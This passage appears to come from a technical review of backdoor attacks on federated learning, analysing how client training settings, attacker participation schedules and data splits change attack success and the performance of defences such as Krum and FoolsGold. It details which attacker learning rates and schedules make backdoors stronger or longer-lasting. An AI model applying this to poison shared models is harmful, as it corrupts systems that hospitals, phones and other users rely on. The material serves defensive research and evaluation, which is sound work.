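The learning-rate schedule in *Chameleon* favours the attacker more directly. The benign clients' learning rate peaks at 0.2 in round 500 and then falls to a floor of 0.0001 around round 2,000. One of the paper's attacks starts in round 1,800 and runs for 230 rounds with a malicious learning rate of 0.01. The benign rate is about 0.027 at the start, drops below the malicious rate around round 1,925, and is a hundredth of the malicious rate for the last 30 rounds.

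### A model with two groups

To explain why these settings matter, Lachnit and Karame treat the clients as two groups. The benign group tries to reduce a loss F_b, which measures errors on ordinary inputs, and the malicious group tries to reduce a loss F_m, which is low when the backdoor works. Let ρ be the malicious share of the clients, r the benign learning rate, and βr the malicious learning rate. If every client takes one training step per round, then

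$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - r\left[(1-\rho)\,\nabla F_b(\theta^t) + \rho\beta\,\nabla F_m(\theta^t)\right]$$

where ∇F_b and ∇F_m are the gradients of the two losses. If the two gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions, the attacker wins when ρβ > 1 − ρ. With 10% malicious clients, its learning rate must be more than nine times the benign one.

Epochs and batch size determine how many steps a client takes per round. A client with 500 images takes about 16 steps with two epochs and batches of 64, but about 160 with ten epochs and batches of 32. More steps usually move the local model further. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, so it also moves the model further when successive steps point the same way. Weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each step, which makes it harder to maintain the large parameter changes a backdoor may need.

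The first test of the model used a very small network that classifies points in a square, with a backdoor that mislabels some of the points. Raising the benign learning rate increased the average malicious loss over 200 rounds. Raising the attacker's learning rate, β, helped the attacker, but each increase helped less than the last. This suggested that benign clients could cap the attack's success whatever learning rate the attacker chose.

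### What happened on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used the same set-up as the FCBA runs above, with 10 malicious clients among 100, a 200-round attack and 4,000 further rounds. They trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, and the server selected 10 clients per round. The data split used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. Clean accuracy reached 86.06% before the attack began in round 1,000.

Besides A3FL, Lachnit and Karame tested Chameleon, which trains the malicious model with a contrastive loss; DarkFed, which trains on substitute data; and FCBA, the scaled split-trigger attack. They changed one of the benign clients' settings at a time and, for each value, tried several values of the same setting for the attacker. The table shows the drop in the highest ASR during the attack, in percentage points.

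| Change in the benign setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 | similar at 0.05 and 0.2; too high a rate harms it |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 | falls by up to 24.8 points |
| Epochs, 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 | changes by under 3 points, or up to 6.3 for FCBA |
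| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | no clear trend | changes by under 1 point, except for FCBA |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 | falls by up to 2.4 points, or 6.2 for FCBA |

The settings' ranges differ, so the rows don't show which settings matter most. For example, the learning rate rises tenfold, while the batch size falls only to a quarter of its starting value. FCBA has no clear trend for batch size because its scaled updates destroyed the model at some settings, as described earlier.

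The backdoors' lifespans fell by much more than their ASR during the attack. The maximum lifespan fell by 87% to 100% with the higher learning rate, by 47% to 85% with higher momentum, and by 62% to 100% with stronger weight decay. It fell by more than 91% with more epochs and by more than 70% with smaller batches. Smaller batches lowered A3FL's ASR by only 3.9 points during the attack but by 44.7 points afterwards, and stronger weight decay lowered it by 1.8 points during the attack and 35.1 points afterwards.

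The learning rates in the table are starting values. The benign rate shrank by 0.1% per round, so a starting rate of 0.1 had fallen to about 0.037 when the attack began and about 0.0006 by the end of the follow-up period. Benign updates therefore did less and less to remove a backdoor that survived the first few hundred rounds. Comparing these lifespans with another study's requires both learning rate schedules. A constant learning rate gave the same trends, but clean accuracy fell further as the rate rose.

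In a regression on all the results, a higher benign learning rate and more epochs significantly reduced the ASR during the attack. For the ASR after the attack and the lifespan, weight decay and batch size were significant too. Momentum was not significant for any of the three. Together, the benign settings explained only 19% of the variance in ASR during the attack, 16% afterwards and 17% in lifespan.

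These low figures mean that an operator could not use the regression to predict how a particular attack would perform. The benign settings may still matter, because the regression fitted only linear effects and left out which attack was used and the attacker's own settings, both of which clearly cause large differences.

### Why the server learning rate works the other way

A higher benign learning rate lowered the ASR during the attack, yet Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate raised it. The equation for the two groups can explain much of the difference. Suppose that the model has one parameter, the benign clients pull it towards 0, and the attacker pulls it towards 1. With simple quadratic losses, the parameter levels off at

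$$\theta^* = \frac{\rho\beta}{(1-\rho) + \rho\beta}$$

The server learning rate η multiplies both groups' updates, so it affects how fast the parameter reaches this level but not the level itself. If the attack ends before the parameter levels off, a higher η produces a stronger backdoor. Raising the benign clients' learning rate lowers the level if the attacker keeps its own rate fixed. With 10% malicious clients and a malicious rate of 0.2, raising the benign rate from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers β from 2 to 1, and the parameter levels off at 0.10 instead of 0.18.

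However, an attacker who sees the benign learning rate double can double its own. This restores β, and the benign rate then affects only the speed, as η does. Lachnit and Karame let the attacker choose the best of several rates, yet the highest ASR still fell. Larger benign updates alone therefore cannot explain the fall, and something must have stopped the attacker from matching them.

One candidate is that training becomes unstable when the malicious rate is too high. The malicious rates that gave the highest ASR fit this idea:

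| Attack | Best β at a benign rate of 0.05 | Best β at a benign rate of 0.5 | Fall in highest ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| FCBA | 2 | 1 | 32.3 |
| DarkFed | 5 | 1 | 41.3 |
| Chameleon | 10 | 0.5 | 51.8 |

The attacks that needed the largest reductions in β also lost the most, but four attacks are too few to establish a pattern. A3FL may have held up mainly because it optimises its trigger, and Chameleon's best β may not mean much because its ASR depended little on the malicious rate.

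Lachnit and Karame give two reasons for the effect of the benign learning rate. A higher rate makes the benign updates larger, and training with large steps acts as regularisation, which helps the model learn general patterns and may make it harder to plant a backdoor. Their experiments change both at once. An earlier study, *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021), supports the link between learning rate and update size. In its experiments with one malicious client and rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the global model changed in proportion to the rate. The study did not test whether larger benign updates alone weaken a backdoor.

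Weight decay is the closest thing to a separate test of regularisation, because it doesn't rely on larger benign updates. It had little effect during the attack but a large effect afterwards. However, it also shrinks the parameters that store the backdoor, so its effect may differ from that of large steps.

A simulation could separate the two reasons. Benign clients would train at the low rate in one run and the high rate in another, and the experimenter would rescale the updates in each run to the length that the other rate produces. Both runs should start from the same model. In the published experiments, the benign rate apparently differed from the first round onward, so the models may already have differed when the attack began. Batch size needs a similar test, because smaller batches mean both more steps and noisier ones. The experimenter could keep the number of steps constant by adjusting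 the number of epochs.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can read the benign settings before choosing its own, so Lachnit and Karame built two adaptive attackers. The greedy attacker uses the earlier experiments to look up the best response to each benign setting separately. For example, if the benign learning rate is 0.2, it sets A3FL's learning rate to 0.4. The stochastic attacker searches over all its settings jointly, using NSGA-II, an algorithm that repeatedly combines and modifies the best candidates found so far. Each attacker has an unconstrained version and one that may lower clean accuracy by at most five percentage points.

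The greedy attacker takes little compute but can fail badly, because settings that work well separately may not work together. In the DarkFed attack on plain averaging, the greedy settings reduced clean accuracy to 11.4% and the ASR to 0.2%, while the stochastic attacker kept clean accuracy at 84.3% and reached an ASR of 16.7%. In the A3FL attack on Bulyan, the greedy attacker's ASR was 29.6% and the stochastic attacker's was 86.6%. If only the greedy attacker had been tested, Bulyan would have seemed a fairly good defence, although it offered almost no protection against the stochastic attacker.

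This also matters for the recommended setting, because Lachnit and Karame chose it by testing against only the greedy attacker. They considered the two attackers similar enough on average to justify the reduced testing, and then tested the chosen setting against both.

### The recommended setting

No setting gives both the highest clean accuracy and the lowest ASR. Lachnit and Karame therefore looked for Pareto-optimal settings, where no alternative is better on both measures. They tested learning rates of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, weight decays of 0.0005 and 0.001, 10 and 20 epochs, and batch sizes of 16 and 32, with momentum fixed at 0.9. They ran these 24 combinations for each pairing of the four attacks with five server rules: plain averaging, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. To save time, they shortened the attack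 to 100 rounds and the follow-up to 1,000.

One recommendation for benign clients is a learning rate of 0.15 that decays by 0.1% per round, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, 10 epochs and a batch size of 32. The most common published values are a learning rate of 0.1, two epochs and a batch size of 64, with the same momentum and weight decay.

The recommended values for weight decay, epochs and batch size all lie at the edge of the tested range nearest to the usual defaults. An intermediate value, such as five epochs, might give a better balance, but the search could not have found it.

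For A3FL against plain averaging, the results were:

| Measure | Original settings | Greedy | Greedy, constrained | Stochastic | Stochastic, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy during the attack (%) | 86.9 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 84.0 |
| ASR during the attack (%) | 95.6 | 81.9 | 80.2 | 85.3 | 74.5 |
| ASR after the attack (%) | 74.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 10.7 | 23.0 |
| Lifespan (rounds) | 1,000 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 14 |

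The four columns on the right use the recommended benign setting. The paper's headline figures for A3FL combine results for two of these attackers. The 10.3-point fall in ASR during the attack is for the unconstrained stochastic attacker. The 51.5-point fall after it, the 98.6% shorter lifespan and the 2.9-point loss of clean accuracy are for the constrained one. Clean accuracy fell by 7.1 points against the unconstrained attacker. The original lifespan of 1,000 rounds is also the length of the follow-up, so the true reduction in lifespan may be larger.

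A3FL's backdoor therefore disappeared soon after the attacker left but still worked most of the time while the attacker was present. The shorter lifespan would help an operator little if malicious clients stay in the system permanently, but it helps a lot against an attack of limited length. Across all 20 pairings of attacks and server rules, the average lifespan fell from 169 rounds to fewer than two.

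The other attacks gave mixed results during the attack. Each cell shows the ASR with the original settings, then the ASR with the recommended benign setting and the unconstrained stochastic attacker.

| Server rule | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.6 → 85.3 | 72.3 → 12.3 | 22.4 → 16.7 | 52.6 → 3.4 |
| FoolsGold | 95.0 → 72.8 | 71.5 → 11.6 | 12.2 → 12.7 | 39.4 → 23.5 |
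| Multi-Krum | 83.1 → 57.4 | 29.3 → 15.1 | 14.1 → 16.8 | 7.0 → 27.2 |
| Krum | 15.7 → 57.4 | 9.8 → 19.6 | 10.9 → 10.7 | 9.8 → 12.1 |

Under plain averaging with no defence, Chameleon's ASR fell almost to the 10% expected from random guessing. The *Chameleon* paper reported a lifespan of 661 rounds at the same Dirichlet parameter. The rerun with the original training settings gave 312 rounds, and the recommended setting gave zero. The rerun compressed Chameleon's learning rate schedule and shortened the attack, which may explain part of the gap between 661 and 312.

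Combined with the recommended setting, FoolsGold reduced the lifespan of A3FL's backdoor from 994 rounds to 8 without lowering clean accuracy. Krum reached a clean accuracy of only 55% to 62% under all four attacks. Longer local training probably makes each client's model fit its own data more closely, which is a serious problem for Krum because it keeps only one model per round.

Krum also let through more of the A3FL attack than before. Lachnit and Karame suggest that earlier papers overstated how well some defences work because they tested attackers that did not adapt. But longer benign training may also have weakened Krum by spreading the honest updates further apart. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the benign settings and the attacker changed together. Running the adaptive attackers with the original benign settings would separate them.

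Lachnit and Karame also conclude that well-chosen settings may make a separate defence unnecessary, because the average ASR under the stochastic attacker was about the same without a defence (29.4%) as with one (29.5%). However, the first average includes FCBA's 3.4%, which came from a ruined model with a clean accuracy of 11.6%. Excluding FCBA raises the average without a defence to 38.1%. The claim is reasonable for Chameleon and DarkFed, but it does not hold in general, since A3FL reached 85.3%.

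The recommended setting also requires more computation than Lachnit and Karame suggest. They report that the model reached 80% clean accuracy in 164 rounds, compared with 247 under the usual defaults, and conclude that total computation rises little or not at all. But each selected client trains for ten epochs per round instead of two. Over all rounds, that is 1,640 epochs for each client slot instead of 494, or 3.3 times as much local training. Communication falls by a third, which may suit hospitals with fast computers but not phones.

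### How widely the results apply

The learning rate trend also held with two larger image models. When the benign rate rose from 0.05 to 0.5, FCBA's highest ASR fell by 39.9 points with MobileNetV2 and 44.4 points with VGG17. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, raising the rate lowered clean accuracy by up to 20.8 points, so an operator could use only part of the range that worked on CIFAR-10.

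The number of benign epochs affected a simple data-poisoning attack even more than it affected the four main attacks. The simple attack's highest ASR fell by 70.7 points when benign clients trained for 20 epochs instead of two. The same change lowered the highest ASR of IBA, which generates a separate trigger for each image, by only 4.4 points. For every benign learning rate, there was also a malicious learning rate at which IBA's lifespan reached the full 4,000 rounds. Lachnit and Karame explain that IBA's triggers can mislead a model that contains no backdoor. If so, benign training cannot remove the effect by overwriting a backdoor.

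All of these experiments used images. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested language models and found that an attack remained effective across several batch sizes and numbers of local steps. But the attacker in that study is the server, so benign clients do not compete with malicious ones for influence, and the result neither supports nor contradicts the image experiments.

The trend can also reverse in other forms of federated learning. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) studies vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different information about the same people. Its attack became more accurate as the learning rate rose, and batch size made little difference. The attack relies on the model separating the classes well, so better training also helps the attacker.

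No one appears to have independently replicated the recommended setting yet, and new papers still use other values. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) uses two epochs, batches of 64 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 1% per round. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) uses a learning rate of 0.05 and two local iterations. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), each benign client draws a learning rate between 0.003 and 0.005 and trains for one to three epochs.

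That last choice is meant to imitate natural differences between clients. Lachnit and Karame argue that operators are unlikely to allow such differences. When they let every client choose its settings at random, clean accuracy stayed below 25% in four of six tests. Their clients varied five settings, including momentum and weight decay, so smaller differences may be harmless.

Copying the recommended values into these newer experiments would not reproduce the original conditions. In the first of the three, 20 clients share 50,000 images, so each holds 2,500 on average. Ten epochs with batches of 32 would take about 790 local steps per round, compared with 160 in the original experiments. Experimenters testing the recommendation on another task should report the number of local steps and retune the learning rate for clean accuracy.

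A defence paper that uses only the old defaults may also overstate how much its defence helps. A defence might lower Chameleon's ASR from 72% to 10% with those defaults, but the recommended benign setting alone reached 12% with plain averaging. Testing the defence with both the old and the tuned settings, against an attacker who adapts to each, would show how much the defence adds.

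## Who takes part, when the attack runs and how the data are split

The same attack can deliver one poisoned update or thousands, depending on how often the server selects the malicious clients. In a simulation, the experimenter controls this selection, and published papers handle it in very different ways.

### How many poisoned updates each scheme delivers

Bagdasaryan et al. and Xie et al. run single-round attacks, in which each attacker takes part once and scales its update. In *Attack of the Tails*, an attacker takes part once every fixed number of rounds. In *Neurotoxin* and in Xie et al.'s multi-round attack, the server selects all the attackers together throughout the attack window. Dao et al. fix a pool of malicious clients and let the server sample from all clients at random, so an attacker sends a poisoned update whenever the server picks it.

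The table applies these schemes to 300 rounds with 100 clients, 10 selected per round.

| Scheme | Rounds with an attacker | Poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, one round | 1 | 1 |
| Ten attackers, once each | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| One attacker every tenth round | 30 | 30 |
| One attacker every round | 300 | 300 |
| Pool of ten attackers, sampled at random | about 201 | about 300 |
| Four attackers together every round | 300 | 1,200 |
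| Ten attackers together every round | 300 | 3,000 |

In the last row, attackers fill the whole round, so papers that select all attackers together must use fewer attackers or larger rounds. Even four attackers selected together supply 40% of the updates in every round, although they make up only 4% of the clients. Reporting the 4% without the selection scheme is very misleading about the attack's strength.

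Random sampling gives the same average number of malicious updates as fixing one attacker per round, but some rounds have no attacker and others have several. The total has a standard deviation of about 16, so most random seeds will give between 270 and 330 malicious updates. A defence set to expect one malicious update per round would face more than one in about a quarter of randomly sampled rounds, but never under the fixed scheme.

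Chen and colleagues object to fixed participation because real servers choose clients at random. They calculate that an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients in a round, with 99% probability, would have to control 71 of the 100 clients. (The exact figure is 69, because the server doesn't pick the same client twice in a round.) Random sampling therefore makes large coordinated attacks unrealistic, but persistent attacks remain realistic. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row. With ten malicious clients, the chance that at least one takes part in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%, and such a run is almost certain to occur somewhere in 300 rounds.

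### Starting early or late

Recent evaluations usually start the attack when the model has nearly converged, which favours the attacker because backdoors planted early in training soon fade. Dao and colleagues, for example, start their attack on CIFAR-10 in round 2,001.

An early start weakens the result mainly when the attack also ends early. If the attacker stays until the end, the starting round should matter much less. An attacker present from round 1 to round 2,300 would send about 2,300 poisoned updates instead of 300, but the first 2,000 would mostly be wasted. A real attacker can wait, so a late start is a reasonable worst case.

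Starting an evaluation late can hide a serious problem with a defence if the defence starts from a model already trained with plain averaging, as in BackFed. When Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch with FoolsGold on handwritten characters, its clean accuracy was only 10.2%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. An evaluation that starts late should therefore include a run from scratch without attackers, to check that the defence can produce a usable model.

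### Three findings that changed with the set-up

Xie and colleagues found that splitting a trigger among several attackers made the backdoor stronger and more persistent than giving them all the same trigger. Dao and colleagues found the opposite. With random sampling and the same total number of trigger pixels, the split trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 was about 20 points lower than a fixed pattern's. The split trigger's ASR peaked at 46.1%, so its lifespan by the usual 50% threshold was zero. On FEMNIST, the split trigger never established a backdoor.

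Dao and colleagues attribute the reversal to which clients take part in each round. In the original multi-round attack, the server selects all the attackers together, so the model learns every piece of the trigger in each round. Under random sampling, if ten attackers share four pieces as evenly as possible, all four pieces appear in the same round only about once in 600 rounds. When Dao and colleagues restored conditions similar to the original ones, the split trigger became stronger and lasted longer.

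But restoring the original scheme, with four attackers in every round, also produces four times as many poisoned updates as the random pool does on average. Xie and colleagues' single-round attack also worked with the pieces arriving in different rounds, although those updates were scaled. A fairer test of coordination would be to select four attackers together in every fourth round, which gives 300 poisoned updates in 300 rounds, the same as the random pool's average.

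The second finding is that the results of *Neurotoxin* and *Chameleon*, the two attacks designed to last, depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. *Neurotoxin* confines the poisoned update to parameters that benign clients rarely change, and each attacker uses its own data to identify them. Attackers with different data choose different parameters, so they spread the backdoor over more of the model, including parts that benign clients do update. In *Chameleon*, the attackers differ in the image features they learn.

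Dao and colleagues give each malicious client a separate dataset in their main experiments, while in the original papers the malicious clients share one. Neither choice is clearly more realistic. Malicious clients begin with different data, but an attacker who controls them all can copy data between them. An evaluation that tests only separate datasets may therefore underestimate these attacks.

Dao and colleagues also report that attacks with optimised triggers are weaker on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to small greyscale images leaving less room to optimise a trigger. A3FL's ASR was 37 points lower on FEMNIST, slightly below that of a fixed pattern, but IBA's fell by only about two points. The two tasks also differ in their models, numbers of classes, clients per round and data splits, so the image format may not be the cause. In a later benchmark with three malicious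 clients present in every round, A3FL reached an ASR of nearly 100% on FEMNIST against several defences. Its weakness in the earlier test may therefore have had more to do with participation than with greyscale images.

### TFLlib's idealised and practical settings

Chen and colleagues used TFLlib to measure how much unrealistic conditions exaggerate how well attacks work. They tested six backdoor attacks on images, four of which they could also run on text and tables. The tests used 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round and 1% to 10% of clients malicious. In the idealised setting, clients hold similar data, train for the same number of epochs and never lose their connection. In the practical setting, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 makes the data uneven, slower devices train for fewer epochs, and some clients drop out before the server combines the updates. FEMNIST keeps its natural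 division by writer in both settings.

Several attacks were almost uniformly strong in the idealised setting. In the practical one, the results depended heavily on the dataset:

- On hospital records, the split trigger, model replacement and *Neurotoxin* were much weaker, but an attack that uses rare real inputs as triggers stayed effective.
- On shopping records, where model replacement largely failed, the split trigger succeeded only at some proportions of malicious clients.
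- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still reached a high ASR.

Chen and colleagues plot these results but don't state how large the drops were. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimate the risk, but this conclusion fits the two tabular datasets much better than the images and text.

They also attribute the weaker attacks partly to random participation. However, their two settings are defined to differ only in data, devices and connections, and the server appears to sample clients at random in both. If so, the comparison cannot show the effect of random participation. Separating the causes would require changing one condition at a time, starting from the idealised setting with a fixed schedule of attackers.

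The dropout rate is also unclear. TFLlib draws each client's connection quality from a truncated normal distribution whose spread is given as 0.1. If the drawn value is the probability of dropping out, the average client drops out in about 8% of rounds if 0.1 is the standard deviation, but in about 25% if it is the variance.

Chen and colleagues average the ASR over the last tenth of training, to avoid relying on the final round, and report how much it varies. The variation was often large, and a higher proportion of attackers did not always produce a stronger attack. Chance could account for some of this. For text and tables, the last tenth is 50 rounds, and a single malicious client takes part in about five of them but could easily take part in three or seven. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how much of the instability comes from the attack itself.

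### Very rare attackers in very large systems

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that published attacks assume an unrealistic number of malicious clients. They studied untargeted poisoning in systems such as phone keyboards, which can have billions of clients. Published attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, which would be 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. An attacker would have to buy and modify devices, rent a large botnet or compromise a popular app, and then avoid detection. Someone with that much access could make money more easily through bank fraud or ransomware.

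They therefore consider it practical for an attacker to compromise at most 0.1% of clients if it only poisons data, and 0.01% if it manipulates the updates directly. With 50 clients per round, the server would receive a poisoned update once every 20 rounds on average under the first limit, and once every 200 rounds under the second. Dao and colleagues' attackers send an average of one per round.

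At these limits, even plain averaging usually lost little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, poisoned data reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and manipulated updates reduced it to 82.9%. Shejwalkar and colleagues give inconsistent figures for handwritten characters, reporting a ten-point loss from manipulated updates in their introduction but about two points in their results. With a norm bound, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the loss was at most about one point on every dataset. They explain that the model has time to recover because most rounds contain no attacker.

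Khan and colleagues obtained a similar result with a text dataset that has about 340,000 users. An untargeted attack had no effect on plain averaging when less than 2% of clients were malicious. Rare participation cannot fully explain this, because if 2% of clients were malicious, about 64% of the 50-client rounds would include at least one of them. The server's use of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each step, may also have limited the damage.

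These results do not carry over directly to backdoors, because an untargeted attacker has to keep counteracting the benign clients' updates, while a backdoor attacker may need only one successful round. Even an attacker who sends one poisoned update every 200 rounds on average has a 78% chance of taking part at least once in 300 rounds. Against plain averaging, a single scaled update can be enough, and on Dao and colleagues' two language tasks the backdoor was still working 200 rounds after the attack. Rare participation offers little protection if the backdoor lasts longer than the gap between the attacker's selections.

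Rare participation and a norm bound protect much better together than either does alone, at least if benign clients do correct the backdoor. In the earlier simplified example, a malicious client present in every round eventually pushed the model four times as far as a working backdoor required. If the attacker takes part only every 20th round, the model never moves more than about a third of the required distance.

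Average results can also hide successful attacks on a minority of clients. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, measured the ASR separately for each client. With 0.5% of clients compromised, their attack had a success rate above 70% on 15% of benign clients, despite robust aggregation. If the attack had no effect on the other benign clients, the average ASR could be as low as 10.5%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing in a ten-class task. Clients whose data resembled the attackers' were at greater risk, and the attack needed fewer compromised clients when the data were split more unevenly.

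This is important evidence against relying on small numbers of attackers for safety. But these attackers manipulated updates directly, and 0.5% is 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for attackers of that kind. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many devices an attacker can realistically control, which simulations cannot settle.

Rare participation also rules out some defences. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its previous ones and flags clients whose updates don't match. In Khan and colleagues' text experiment, the server would select a given user about once every 6,850 rounds, but training lasted only 1,500 rounds, so most clients would never build up a history to check.

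### When organisations are the clients

When hospitals or banks train a model together, there are usually between 2 and 100 of them, and all of them take part in every round, so sampling gives no protection. One malicious hospital among 20 sends 300 poisoned updates in 300 rounds, as many as the pool of ten attackers in the table, although each of its updates has half the weight.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely in this setting because the organisations are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. An attacker would have to break into one and keep access, or persuade one to risk legal consequences. They therefore tested only data poisoning, with 50 organisations, and found it completely ineffective even against plain averaging.

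That experiment again measured overall accuracy. A backdoor requires only some records with a trigger and a false label. A customer, an employee or a data supplier might be able to insert these without the organisation's knowledge, and a contract between hospitals would not prevent it. Backdoor evaluations for this setting should therefore include an honest organisation with poisoned data as well as one that manipulates its updates.

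Full participation helps the defender in some ways. The number of malicious clients stays the same from round to round, so a suitable trim count does not fail because a round happens to sample too many of them. The server also has every client's full history, which makes defences like FLDetector possible.

### Uneven data and defences that compare clients

Many defences assume that honest updates resemble each other more than they resemble malicious ones. Suppose each client's update is a common update plus a deviation of length s, and the clients' deviations are orthogonal to each other. Three of ten clients also add the same backdoor change, which has length 2 and is orthogonal to the deviations. The squared distance is 2s² between two honest updates or two malicious ones, and 2s² + 4 between an honest update and a malicious one.

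If the data are similar and s = 1, Krum with f = 3 gives each honest update a score of 10 and each malicious one a score of 22, so the two groups are easy to separate. If the data are uneven and s = 3, the scores are 90 and 102. The gap is still 12, but ordinary differences between honest clients can now easily exceed it, and Krum may then select a malicious update.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) measured this effect for 13 defences. Its systems have no central server. Each of 20 clients exchanges models with 10 neighbours, combines the models it receives using an aggregation rule, and averages the result with its own model. Three of the clients are malicious, and all 20 take part in every round. The table shows results for recognising traffic signs, with the data split evenly or by a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. Each figure is the highest ASR among the honest clients,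 in percent.

| Defence | *Neurotoxin*, even | *Neurotoxin*, uneven | A3FL, even | A3FL, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 6.0 | 77.3 | 4.9 | 85.1 |
| MMAD (several distance measures) | 28.6 | 81.0 | 6.7 | 80.1 |
| DFL-Dual (clustering) | 5.5 | 45.6 | 5.1 | 79.8 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 36.4 |
| ABALANCE (adaptive distance limit) | 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.0 | 11.5 | 42.0 | 39.0 |
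| Norm clipping | 35.7 | 29.1 | 58.2 | 52.7 |

Multi-Krum, MMAD and DFL-Dual nearly always worked well when the data were split evenly and failed badly when they were split unevenly. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute this to the defences' reliance on updates being similar or tightly clustered. Results hardly changed for the trimmed mean and norm clipping, which do not judge whole updates by their similarity.

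In what appears to be the same uneven A3FL test, plain averaging reached an ASR of 58.4%. Multi-Krum, MMAD and DFL-Dual all had considerably higher ASRs, probably because they rejected honest clients with unusual data and so gave more weight to the malicious updates they accepted.

ABALANCE also compares models, but it adjusts its limit to the distances it observes. This suggests that comparison can work on uneven data if the limit adapts. However, Bouchiha and colleagues designed ABALANCE themselves, and it did much worse on CIFAR-10. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, *Neurotoxin* reached an ASR of 48.5% against it and IBA reached 91.2%. IBA reached at least 67% against every defence on CIFAR-10, on both even and uneven data, so uneven data cannot explain all the failures.

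Another of their experiments, also with A3FL, traffic signs and three malicious clients, seems to contradict the table. MMAD kept the ASR between 3% and 6% when the Dirichlet parameter varied between 0.3 and 1.0, but the table gives 80.1% at 0.5. A shorter attack in this experiment could explain the difference. The attack in the table ran from round 30 to round 60, while a related test of how much clients rely on their neighbours lasted only six rounds. If so, the length of the attack mattered more here than how uneven the data were.

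The lack of a server also affects these results. On data from phone motion sensors, the similarity-based defence SPP held *Neurotoxin* to an ASR of about 20% with a central server, but let it reach nearly 100% without one. Without a server, each client sees only its neighbours' models and compares them with its own, which may already contain the backdoor. The peak ASR also varied with the pattern of connections, from 65.3% in a large regular network to 97.8% in a ring when no defence was used. The table therefore shows which kinds of defence are vulnerable to uneven data, but its figures are not reliable predictions for systems with a server.

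Khan and colleagues found related problems in systems with a central server. FLDetector caught every malicious client on two simple image datasets but none on FEMNIST, whose data are naturally uneven. Results also depended on how the data were made uneven. A common alternative to the Dirichlet split assigns clients to groups and gives each group extra examples of one class. Clients in the same group then have very similar data, and all clients hold about the same amount. At the most uneven setting tested for each split, the trimmed mean kept accuracy at 75% under an untargeted attack with the grouped split, compared with 59% with the Dirichlet split.

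### What 50 defence papers tested

Khan and colleagues' survey shows how common the easier choices are:

| Choice | Approximate share of papers | Papers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly distributed data | 50% | 25 |
| FedSGD as the training algorithm | 40% | 20 |
| Simple attacks, such as flipped labels or random noise | 40% | 20 |
| MNIST dataset | 30% | 15 |
| Many clients, few selected per round | 24% | 12 |
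| FEMNIST dataset | 20% | 10 |
| Results for individual clients | 4% | 2 |

In the abstract, Khan and colleagues describe the 30% as papers that use only MNIST, but they do not repeat this in the detailed count. They also note that the commonly used datasets are all for image classification.

These choices bias results in different directions. Evenly split data, simple attacks and MNIST make defences look stronger than they are. FedSGD made the trimmed mean look weaker in Khan and colleagues' tests, and a small system in which every attacker takes part in every round is harder to defend than most phone-based systems. A paper that combines evenly split data with a high proportion of attackers could overestimate or underestimate its defence, and the only way to tell which is to vary the two settings separately.

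## Repeating a published result and what gets in the way

An experimenter who wants to vary one setting at a time first has to reproduce the published result under its original settings. Otherwise, a surprising result could come from the new setting, a mistake in the rerun or a mistake in the original.

### The order of work

Each of these steps relies on the ones before it, so a mismatch is easiest to explain at the step where it first appears.

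1. Fix the versions. Preprints and conference papers can report different settings, and repositories change after publication. Record the version of the paper, the exact commit of the code and the versions of its libraries. If old code crashes or gives odd results, a library update or a later edit is a likely cause.
2. List the settings in three columns: the paper's value, the value in the configuration file and the value the program prints when it runs. The last two can differ because command-line options and hard-coded numbers override the file.
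3. Resolve the conflicts. Start with the code's values, which probably produced the published number, and run the paper's values separately. If the two runs differ by more than runs with different seeds do, the conflict matters.
4. Reproduce the clean run, with plain averaging and no attackers, and compare the whole accuracy curve. A curve that reaches the right level too late suggests a wrong learning rate or too few local steps. One that levels off too low suggests a different model, data split or image preprocessing. Also measure the clean model's ASR. If a fixed trigger already scores well above the rate at which the model picks the target class on ordinary inputs, check the trigger and the test set.
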